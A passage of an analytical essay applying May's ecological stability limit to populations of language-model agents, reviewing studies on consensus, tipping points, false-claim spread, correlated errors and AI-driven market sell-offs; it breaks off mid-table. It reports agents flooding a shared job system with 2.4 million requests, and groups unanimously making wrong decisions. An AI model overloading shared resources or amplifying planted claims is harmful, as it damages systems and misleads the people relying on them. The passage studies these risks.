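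Adding agents increased stability here, if stability means getting the same result from run to run. But the result wasn't always what a single agent would have chosen. For one pair of words, Llama agents on their own preferred one word, but populations of six or more settled on the other, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

The two main exceptions to the general pattern were the word pairs "old" and "young", and "less" and "more", on which small Llama populations could agree but large ones couldn't. To find out why, Flint and colleagues wrote equations for an infinitely large population and calculated the eigenvalues near full agreement. For most models and word pairs, agreement on at least one of the words was stable, but for "less" and "more" neither agreement was, so a few deviating agents would draw the others away from agreement.

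This calculation concerns local stability in May's sense, but it doesn't test what happens as *S* grows. The equations track the share of agents with each of 1,365 possible memories, and that number doesn't depend on how many agents there are. Each agent also averages about two meetings per round at any population size, so adding agents doesn't increase the total influence on any one of them.

Even if agreement is unstable, small Llama populations may have reached it by chance. The researchers counted a population as agreeing once at least 98% of its recent meetings had produced a match, and then stopped the simulation. A population of ten agents needed only 30 matches in a row. The researchers did not check how long such an agreement would have lasted.

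*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* used the same recorded probabilities to vary both the number of agents and the links between them. Populations ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In some, any two agents could meet, while in others each agent had only a few fixed neighbours. For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents reached agreement in every run, at every population size and in every type of network.

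Fewer links between agents mostly slowed agreement. With four neighbours each, agents based on the model QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as when any two agents could interact. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

But with "old" and "young", Llama populations of 1,000 or more always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours, and never did when any two agents could meet. Agreement took 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and only 79 with 100,000. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the populations stopped agreeing again. Agents therefore had to keep meeting the same few partners, presumably because neighbours could then settle on a word together before it spread. The effect was consistent for only one pair of words in one model, however, and populations choosing between "less" and "more" failed to agree in nearly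 every run.

### Agreement when everyone sees everyone

The results change when each agent must consider the whole group at once. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents random starting opinions on a choice between two equally good options. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' current opinions and chose again. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.

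Let *m* be the first option's lead, meaning the share of agents who support it minus the share who don't. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

*P* = ½(1 + tanh(β*m*))

where β is what the researchers call the majority force. At β = 0, agents choose at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they follow the majority.

Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(2β)), which is 1.8% when β = 2. A group of 30 therefore has about 0.5 dissenters on average and will soon agree completely, while a group of 500 has about nine and will practically never do so. To keep the average number of dissenters below one, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

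Larger groups thus need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as groups grew. Each of these models therefore had a critical size, beyond which complete agreement would take impractically long. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest size tested. In a separate simulation, 150 Llama agents made a series of decisions, and a group split whenever its members disagreed. The splitting continued until the members of each remaining group kept agreeing.

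Complete agreement is a demanding standard. A group of 500 with nine dissenters fails it, though most operators would probably be satisfied with that result. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo relies on few simulations, with only one run of 1,000 agents. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. De Marzo and colleagues found that the critical size grew quickly with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so current models may have much higher limits.

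The researchers describe large groups as losing stability, but May's theory gives a different picture. If each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average, then

rate of change of *m* = tanh(β*m*) − *m*

Near an even split, this is about (β − 1)*m*, so if β is above 1, a small lead for either option grows and the even split is unstable. If β falls below 1, the even split becomes stable and the group stays divided. These groups stop agreeing because the links become too weak, whereas May's communities become unstable because the links acting on each member become too strong in total. An operator who wanted agents to remain independent would welcome the loss of agreement.

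This also explains why the naming game gave different results. An agent in that game deals with one partner at a time, so it has no more to take in when the population grows, whereas an agent in a group of 1,000 in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment has to weigh 999 opinions. The models could still count long lists about as well as short ones, so the majority force doesn't seem to weaken simply because they miscount.

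Agreement can also be harmful. A follow-up study found that groups of agents that behaved well individually could unanimously make wrong decisions, according to the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Researchers measure the critical mass needed to overturn a settled convention by adding committed agents, which always promote an alternative, and finding the smallest share that converts the rest. In experiments with people, that share was about 25%.

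*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of language-model agents needed to replace a convention depends on which convention is in place and which one those agents promote. In one population, about 3% of agents were enough to replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. An operator who tests a convention against one alternative therefore learns little about how easily others could replace it.

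As populations grew, the share of committed agents needed to overturn them rose in some cases and fell in others, until it levelled off. Beyond that point, the number needed grows in proportion to the population. If the share is 3%, 30 agents can overturn a population of 1,000, and 300 can overturn one of 10,000. Adding reliable agents therefore protects against a fixed number of hostile ones, but adding agents from an open source does not, because the same proportion of the new agents may be hostile.

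More links between agents made the preferred convention harder to overturn among Phi-4 agents but easier among Llama agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, the typical share of committed agents needed to displace the convention that Phi-4 agents preferred was 29% if everyone could meet but 13% if each agent had four neighbours. For Llama agents, the figures were 24% and 31%. Committed agents also had more effect when they had many neighbours, so a population's average number of links is only a rough guide to its resistance.

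### A town that barely responded

A population can also fail because its members don't react enough. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and ran businesses, and business owners could change prices and wages. The simulation accounted for every rupee.

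The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists with runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often. They measured how far a change in demand spreads through the economy, which is closest to measuring how strongly the members of a community affect one another.

| | Many tourists compared with few |
|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals | 12 times |
| Business revenue | 4.62 times |
| Businesses making any sales | 1.50 times |
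| Revenue per active business | 3.07 times |
| Total wages | 1.03 times |

The small difference in wages could be due to chance. Since wages hardly changed, their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices in town, whether there were few tourists or many.

Money given directly to agents hardly moved either. In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, and 13 simulated days later they still had 96.7% of the extra money. The researchers estimated that agents spent 3–4% of it, compared with 20–50% for human households.

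In May's sense, a stable system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance. Although large changes in demand barely affected wages and prices in this town, the agents who received money showed almost no sign of returning to their equilibrium. At the observed rate, their extra wealth would take more than a year to fall to 37% of its original size. The links between agents and their self-regulation were both very weak, so the town would mostly stay where a disturbance left it.

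The town also looked more stable than it was because most runs were short. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks.

The design partly explains the result, because prices stayed the same unless an owner chose to change them, and owners did so only about 18 times among 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues didn't test whether owners would have responded if reminded that they could raise wages. Replacing the model changed every outcome they measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. They had planned to vary the number of agents but dropped those runs when they changed how they ran the models. The experiment therefore shows that a town of 100 can be unresponsive, but not whether a town of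 20 or 500 would respond more.

### What the experiments varied

The table shows how far the experiments separated number, connectance and interaction strength.

| Experiment | Number of agents | Links between agents | Strength of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's game | 10 to 80 | Agents chose what to share | Not measured |
| *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* | 1 to 8 | Everyone reads everyone | Not measured |
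| De Marzo and colleagues | 10 to 1,000 | Everyone sees everyone | Measured, but changed with group size |
| *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* | 2 to at least 10,000 | Anyone can meet anyone | Set by the model |
| *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* | 1,000 to 100,000 | Varied separately | Set by the model |
| Regmi and colleagues | 100 | Not varied | Set by the model |

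None of the experiments separately varied the number of agents, the number of neighbours each agent had, and how strongly agents responded to one another. The network study came closest, because it changed the first two independently. Comparing models doesn't isolate the third, because models differ in many other ways too. The choice of model often mattered at least as much as the number of agents. Depending on the model, 80 agents could merge most of their work or very little of it, and the largest group that could agree ranged from about 30 agents to more than 1,000.

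In the clearest cases of harm, each agent had to deal with more conflicting code changes, a longer discussion or a longer list of opinions as the group grew. In the naming game, where the number of meetings per agent stayed the same, most populations could grow a hundredfold and still agree. This pattern is consistent with the part of May's theory in which stability depends on the number of partners each member has rather than the total number of members. The support is weak because the experiments also differed in their tasks and models, and none of them gave groups of different sizes the same small disturbance and timed their recovery. No experiment with language-model agents has yet tested the trade-off between connectance and strength that May's formula predicts.

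## Can a stability limit be calculated for language-model agents?

Five papers from 2026 give networks of AI agents a threshold much like May's limit. To use such a threshold, we need to know how strongly the agents affect one another and how quickly each returns to normal on its own. Only one of the papers estimated both from the behaviour of language-model agents, in one test with a meaningless codeword and another with planted false claims. Two others report figures for the influence between agents, but these are hard to interpret. The remaining two use numbers chosen to illustrate a theory.

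### How one claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* follows a single false claim through a group that works in rounds. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* currently holds the claim. An agent that holds it drops it in the next round with probability δ. An agent that doesn't hold it may pick it up from any agent whose output it reads, with probability β for each one that holds it. The chance of picking it up from at least one of them is 1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ), so

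next *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

At first hardly any agents hold the claim, so we can ignore products of these small probabilities. This leaves

next *s*ᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + β × (sum of *s*ⱼ over the agents that *i* reads)

Let *A* be the table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern that grows fastest is multiplied in each round by 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). This exceeds 1, and the claim spreads, if

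βρ(*A*) > δ

Here δ replaces self-regulation and β replaces interaction strength. An agent that reads another holding the claim can only become more likely to adopt it, so the links act like those between mutualists. Because their effects don't cancel out, the formula has no square root. If every agent reads *n* others, ρ(*A*) is *n*.

To estimate β and δ, *From Spark to Fire* put a random codeword into groups of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 runs for each arrangement. The last column below follows from the formula.

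| Arrangement of five agents | ρ(*A*) | β | δ | Multiplier per round at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 |
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

For the fully connected group, the threshold is a spectral radius of 0.025/0.37, or about 0.07. Two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of 1, about fifteen times the threshold. Removing agents would slow the spread, from a multiplier of 2.46 with five agents to 1.35 with two, but would not prevent it, because the agents hardly ever drop the codeword.

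The number of agents would matter if they corrected themselves more often. With the same β and a δ of 0.5, two agents would be below the threshold and three would be above it. With four agents, βρ(*A*) is 1.11, so the claim would spread at first even if every agent dropped it after one round.

The estimate of δ may be too low for ordinary mistakes. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to correct it. Once all five agents had repeated the codeword, the researchers also counted them as repeating it in every later round, so they could not record an agent dropping it. When they fitted the model to runs with planted false claims, δ was again no higher than 0.02. But they had worded those claims to sound official or urgent, so agents might drop an ordinary mistake more often.

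We also can't assume that β stays the same in a larger group. It was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads at most one other, and 0.37 where each reads four. Agents may pay less attention to each message when they receive more of them, and this kind of dilution can keep May's radius from growing. But the codeword spread so fast in the denser groups that there were few rounds from which to estimate β.

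The chain is an exception to the threshold because eigenvalues don't show how far an error can travel down a chain. Its spectral radius is 0, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

A group can also be above the threshold without the claim reaching many agents. The researchers added a layer that checks messages before passing them on. In a fully connected group of four agents, it lowered the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05. With δ at 0, the group was still unstable, but the multiplier was only 1.15. With the strictest checks, the claim had reached an average of 8% of the agents by the end of the run.

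### Measuring hallucinations and preferences

A single β treats all links alike. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) instead uses a matrix *P* that gives, for each pair of agents, the probability that one adopts a claim made by the other. This probability rises with the claiming agent's confidence and the link's structural importance, and falls as the two agents disagree more. The main text gives no values for the weights of these three factors.

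The model tracks each agent's hallucination rate, the share of its claims that are wrong and unsupported. In each round, *P* multiplies the current rates, and the agents add new errors. Old errors fade if ρ(*P*) is below 1.

Jamshidi tested groups of agents on 1,317 factual questions, usually with six agents running on three different models. But the paper reports a "reproduction number", the average total influence that an agent receives, instead of ρ(*P*). The two are equal if every agent receives the same total, but otherwise they can fall on opposite sides of 1. For example, in a star with one hub, five outer agents and links of strength 0.5 in both directions, the average total is 0.83. By that measure errors should fade, but ρ(*P*) is 0.5 × √5, or 1.12, so they grow.

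The most relevant test varied the number of agents while Jamshidi deliberately introduced errors.

| Agents | Reproduction number | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 9.4% |
| 6 | 1.08 | 11.8% |
| 9 | 1.19 | 13.9% |
| 12 | 1.31 | 15.7% |

Larger groups did worse, as May's limit predicts, but the reproduction number rose by less than half. If every agent had read every other and the links had kept their strength, it would have risen to 5.5 times its original value, because each agent would have had 11 partners instead of two. Either the links weakened or agents read a smaller share of the group, and we can't tell which from the results.

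The changes from round to round are harder to reconcile with the model. In one test, Jamshidi biased the tool that checks the agents' claims, and the reproduction number was 1.21. The hallucination rate rose from 8.9% to 16.4% over five rounds, in steps of 2.3, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points. With a multiplier of about 1.2 and a constant supply of new errors, each step should have been larger than the last.

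In another test, the reproduction number was about 0.8, and the hallucination rate still rose. This doesn't contradict the model, because new errors can accumulate in a stable system, as the shock did in the simulated financial fleet. At 0.8, they level off at five times the number added each round. A rising error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a group is unstable. For groups without introduced errors, the paper gives a reproduction number of 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another, so I wouldn't rely on the exact values.

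*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measured the influence of one agent on another more directly. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-chat, chose among five ways of answering, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. In each round, one agent wrote two answers and another judged which was better. The winning method's weight then rose by 8%, and the losing method's fell by 4%. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the first agent's preferences had moved relative to their original size, and used the result as the matrix entry for the judge's influence. The average for each of the six links was between 0.14 and 0.30.

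The spectral radius of the whole matrix was 1.39, which Liu classes as a cascade. But Liu set every diagonal entry to 1, so in this model an agent left alone never returns to its original preferences. Without that self-regulation, any loop of influence pushes the spectral radius above 1, however weak the links are. Liu acknowledges this and treats the amount above 1 as the meaningful part. The entries also record only how far preferences moved, not in which direction, so a judge that pushed an agent back towards its usual preferences would count as destabilising.

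Much of the measured influence may be due to chance. When Liu replaced the judges' decisions with coin flips, the links averaged 0.17 with coin flips and 0.15 with real judges. In a second comparison, they averaged 0.13 with coin flips and 0.20 with real judges. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Liu also ran a group in which every agent judged every other agent, and found that the variety of the agents' methods, measured as entropy, fell by 0.9–1.6%. But the agents started with equal weights on all five methods, which is the greatest variety possible, so any change in the weights would have reduced it.

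Liu also found that when three judges voted, the target's preferences moved 69% less on average than with one judge. Chance doesn't explain this result so easily, because the majority of three random votes is as random as a single vote, so voting should not have reduced random drift. An operator might therefore be able to weaken the links between agents by having several of them review each piece of work.

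### A limit that rises with the number of agents

For one kind of network, a larger group can tolerate more coupling. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, considers several models in one institution that keep adjusting themselves after deployment. Let *x*ᵢ be the distance of model *i* from its steady state. Apart from random noise, the model is

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = −α*x*ᵢ − γ × (weighted average of the other models' deviations)

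Here α is self-regulation and γ is the coupling, the total influence of the other models on each model. The weights in the matrix *A* add up to 1 for each model. Because of the minus sign, a model moves down when the others are above their steady states.

A pattern for which *A* has the eigenvalue ν grows at the rate −α − γν. The pattern in which all models rise together has ν = 1, so it fades faster than a deviation would without coupling. Only patterns with a negative ν can grow, and the system becomes unstable when

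γ > α/|λmin(*A*)|

where λmin(*A*) is the most negative eigenvalue.

In a complete network, the least stable patterns are those in which some models rise, others fall, and the deviations sum to zero. If one of *K* models is above its steady state by *x*, the others are below theirs by an average of *x*/(*K* − 1). They push it further up, but this push weakens as *K* grows. With α = 0.1, the network remains stable up to a coupling of 0.40 with five models and 0.90 with ten.

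In a star, the hub can rise by 1 while every outer model falls by 1. The outer models' average is then −1 however many there are, so the limit stays at 0.10. In a ring, the limit is 0.124 with five models but only 0.10 with ten, because neighbours can alternate perfectly between high and low only when the number of models is even.

The complete network's limit rises because each model divides a fixed total influence among its links and because the models push one another in opposite directions. The next table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately in a complete network, with α = 0.1. Where the total isn't divided, the coupling is the strength of each link.

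| How a model responds to the others | Limit with 5 models | Limit with 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction, total divided (Nagaraj) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Opposite direction, not divided | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same direction, total divided | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same direction, not divided | 0.025 | 0.011 |

The limit rises only when both assumptions hold. Even then, the limit per link is no higher in the larger network, because 0.40 divided among four links and 0.90 divided among nine both give 0.10.

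Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards a weighted average of a shared target and the other models, but the equation doesn't represent such a pull. If each model moved in proportion to the gap between the others' average and its own position, none of these networks would become unstable, however strong the coupling, because models that differed would move closer together and models that agreed would exert no pull. The equation better fits agents that share responsibility for a total. For example, several purchasing agents stocking one warehouse might each order less when the others order too much, and their corrections could overshoot.

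Disturbances can also grow temporarily when the coupling is below the stability limit. In a star of five models, some disturbances grow at first once the coupling exceeds 0.08, and with ten models this threshold falls to 0.06. A larger star is therefore more prone to temporary growth, even though its stability limit stays at 0.10.

Nagaraj simulated these equations with five and ten models but didn't test them on trained networks. The simulations can confirm the mathematics, but they can't show whether real models interact this way or what values α and γ would have. Nagaraj suggests using 90 to 180 days of observations to estimate both values before relying on the limit.

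### Research organisations that are stable alone

The members of such a network can also be whole organisations. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks when improvements in AI would speed up AI research enough to sustain themselves. A better system makes later research more productive, but further improvements also become harder to find. Burtsev divides the first effect by the second, counting only the gains that survive testing and reach the next system. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the result is above 1, and its effect fades if the result is below 1.

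With several organisations, each one's ratio is a diagonal entry in a matrix. The other entries are what each organisation gains from the others' advances, for example through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. The network amplifies improvements if the spectral radius of this matrix exceeds 1.

Suppose three organisations each have a ratio of 0.6 and gain 0.25 from each of the other two. None could sustain self-improvement alone, but the spectral radius is 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1, so together they could. If the links kept their strength, a fourth such organisation would raise the spectral radius to 1.35. The two pricing agents were unstable together in the same way, although each returned to its usual price when left alone.

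Instability in this model means that the effect of an improvement keeps growing through feedback, not that the organisations break down. It can be temporary, because the ratio falls as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Delays don't change the threshold, since the feedback always reinforces the original improvement, but they limit how fast the effect grows. If every improvement takes half a year to affect later research, a network with a spectral radius of 1.1 can double the effect of an improvement at most about once every 3.6 years, however much research it does.

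Burtsev's argument shows that evaluating each organisation separately could miss joint self-amplification. Nobody has directly estimated the ratios, so we can't use the argument to determine whether any existing group of organisations is close to the threshold. To estimate them, researchers would have to measure how much improvements in AI raise later research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next system, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how much organisations gain from one another.

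### What an operator would have to measure

Stability proofs are missing for systems in which language models influence physical equipment, and they would require a measured bound on the models' errors. *Large Language Models in the Loop* proposes estimating how often an error exceeds any given size, because rare errors can be very large. To apply May's limit to a deployed population of agents, an operator would need similar measurements of how the agents respond to one another.

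The first step is to choose what counts as a deviation, such as the distance of a price from its usual level or the probability that an agent repeats a claim. Without this choice, the interaction strengths have no units. *S* is then the number of agents whose deviations can affect the others during the period being studied.

An operator can use message logs to see which agents read which others, and records of shared files to find further links. But an agent may ignore what it reads, so counting these links can overestimate *C*. It can also underestimate *C* if agents influence one another through a market or a public website. To confirm a link, the operator has to change one agent's output and see whether the other responds.

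The same test gives the strength of the link, but language models can respond differently to identical inputs, so measuring it can take many runs. Suppose an agent's response varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and a change of size 1 in another agent's output shifts the average response by 0.1. To make that shift three times its standard error, the operator would need about 1,800 runs with the change and 1,800 without it. A change three times as large would need about 200 of each, but the response might no longer be proportional to the change.

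Measurement error can also make a population look unstable. If 1,000 agents don't affect one another, but an operator measures every possible link with an independent random error of 0.05, the resulting matrix will have a radius of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. This is greater than *d* = 1, so the operator would wrongly conclude that the population is unstable. The coin flips in Liu's experiment caused a similar problem. Operators should repeat the test with outputs they haven't changed, and subtract the resulting variance before calculating σ.

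They should also record the sign of each effect, because the average strength matters more than σ if all the effects have the same sign, as they did in *From Spark to Fire*. Measuring each link in both directions would give *r*.

To measure *d*, the operator could push one agent away from its usual behaviour, block messages from the others, and record how quickly it recovers. If 60% of the deviation remains after one round, *d* is about 0.5 per round. The agent should keep the memory, tools and standing instructions it has in deployment, since its recovery may depend on them. If it doesn't recover at all, *d* is zero and even a weak reinforcing loop can make the population unstable.

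From these four numbers, the operator can predict how quickly the connected population will recover from a disturbance, then test the prediction by disturbing it and timing the recovery. If the leading eigenvalue is −0.2, for example, the slowest-fading part of the disturbance should halve about every 3.5 units of time. The operator could then add agents, measure all four numbers again and repeat the test, since new agents may change how the existing ones respond to one another. If σ√(*SC*) rose above *d* and the population still recovered, May's limit would not describe that population.

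## What changes when the agents are copies of one another?

In May's model, a new species brings its own links to other species, while more plants of an existing species only change that species' abundance. A thousand running copies of one model with the same instructions are closer to a thousand plants of one species. Because the copies respond alike, their effects on other agents add up instead of partly cancelling, and they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

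Suppose 1,000 agents all affect one another, with σ = 0.03 and *d* = 1. If the links are independent, May's radius is 0.03 × √1,000, or 0.95, which is below *d*, so the population is stable. Now suppose the population consists of ten models with 100 copies each, and all copies of one model have the same effect on every copy of another. If the copies of one model deviate together, their effects on another agent add up to a typical size of 100 × 0.03, or 3. The effects of different models are still independent, so the radius is about 3 × √10, or 9.5.

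We get the same answer if we treat each model as a single species, with *S* = 10 and σ = 3. Identical copies can therefore count as one species, as long as we add up their links. Copies with different tasks, memories or owners fall between one species and many.

### Averaging similar errors

Copies can also fail together without affecting one another at all, and averaging their answers can't remove the errors they share. To see how much averaging still helps, suppose each of *n* agents has a random error with variance 1, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *c*. The variance of the sum contains *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *c*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

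(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*

| Agents | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |

At *c* = 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.5, so going from ten agents to a hundred reduces it very little. A group of *n* agents does as well as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones, a number that can't exceed 1/*c*. At *c* = 0.5, a hundred agents do about as well as two independent ones.

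Ecologists have a similar idea, the insurance hypothesis, which Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed in 1999. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* explains that having more species can make a community's output steadier, because species respond differently to the same conditions. Having more species can also raise average output, because the species best suited to current conditions become dominant.

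The formula describes the steadying effect seen in the grassland experiments. If species fluctuate independently, *c* = 0, and *Environmental heterogeneity modulates the effect of plant diversity on the spatial variability* calls the resulting averaging the portfolio effect. If some species gain when others decline, *c* is negative. Sowing more seed of a single grass would not protect against a drought that kills that grass.

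Raising the average requires some way of giving work to whichever member does it best. In a meadow, this happens automatically through growth, but with AI models a program has to choose. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixed set of questions. The best model answered 92.3% correctly, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Four programs that tried to choose the best model for each question achieved at most 9% of that possible gain.

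### Making the same choice at the same time

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 show how similarly copies can behave when nobody tells them to coordinate. In an early version of the game-building swarm, 30 agents running on the same model started at once, and 18 gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another swarm, each agent was told to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

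In another experiment, the agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Asking constantly might help one agent if the others asked less often, but it overloads the system when they all do it.

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice, as in the naming game, but is harmful when they need to choose different names, tasks or times. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules. Computer networks handle a similar problem by having each machine wait a random time before trying again, which works even if the machines are identical.

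We can't tell from these examples how often such failures happen, and they include no comparison with people or with groups that combine different models. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all run on its models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

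Before language-model agents existed, researchers worried about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than the separate methods it replaces. Others worried that a shared algorithm would reject the same applicants everywhere. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who get offers have more choice.

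Using several different models would solve much of this problem if their mistakes were independent, but they tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

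They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. This comparison overstates the harm from shared errors, because 20 firms that all judged perfectly would pick the same quarter and exclude the other 75%.

Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the averaging formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed,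 they were wrong 9% of the time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

The formula can still make a group look safer than it is, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If all three erred independently, they would all be wrong one time in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong one time in four. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two differ, all three are never wrong at once.

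Chen found that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In the largest test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of the maths problems. A statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 hard science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

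Using different families may help less than using more accurate models. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *c*, they both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*² + *cp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.36, the probability that both agents fail together is 9.8%. Reducing *c* to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while halving *p* instead lowers it to 4.2%. Even if *c* rose to 0.6 as the models improved, halving *p* would lower it to 6.4%. More accurate models can therefore have more similar errors and still fail together less often.

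Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 open models by reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

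An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors when they used the models' written answers and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

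### Automated wealth management

Shared errors do not necessarily cause every kind of collective failure. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage clients' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 American stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk daily and trades. These trades move prices. The agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, but the similarity of their views is based on measurements of real models.

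In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives two random users a 66% chance of sharing a provider. The model assumes that 40% of the variance in an agent's view is specific to its client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all models and 52% is specific to the provider. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

The views of millions of agents are therefore equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Dividing the agents evenly among very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios and likewise found a level of risk that diversification alone can't remove.

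In Kohli's simulations, making the providers more concentrated didn't make market-wide sell-offs worse. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared views mostly move money between stocks. The whole market falls when many agents reduce their risk at once because their automatic rules react to the same price swings.

More adoption made sell-offs worse. When agents managed 1% of the market, their trading lowered prices by at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This minimum drop was 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. This slow growth depends on the assumption that a trade's effect on prices rises with the square root of its size. When the effect was proportional to size and all agents used the automatic rules, the drop rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as their share grew from 5% to 20%.

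Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by advisers with the same views that reviewed each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days.

Concentration did matter when one provider's model was faulty. A false pessimistic signal in the dominant provider's model lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the faulty provider was one of ten equal ones. Having many providers therefore protects against a fault in one model but not against one they all share, since the market fell by about 1.2% with or without a dominant provider when every provider received the signal.

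Kohli also tested several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on severe sell-offs |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None measurable |
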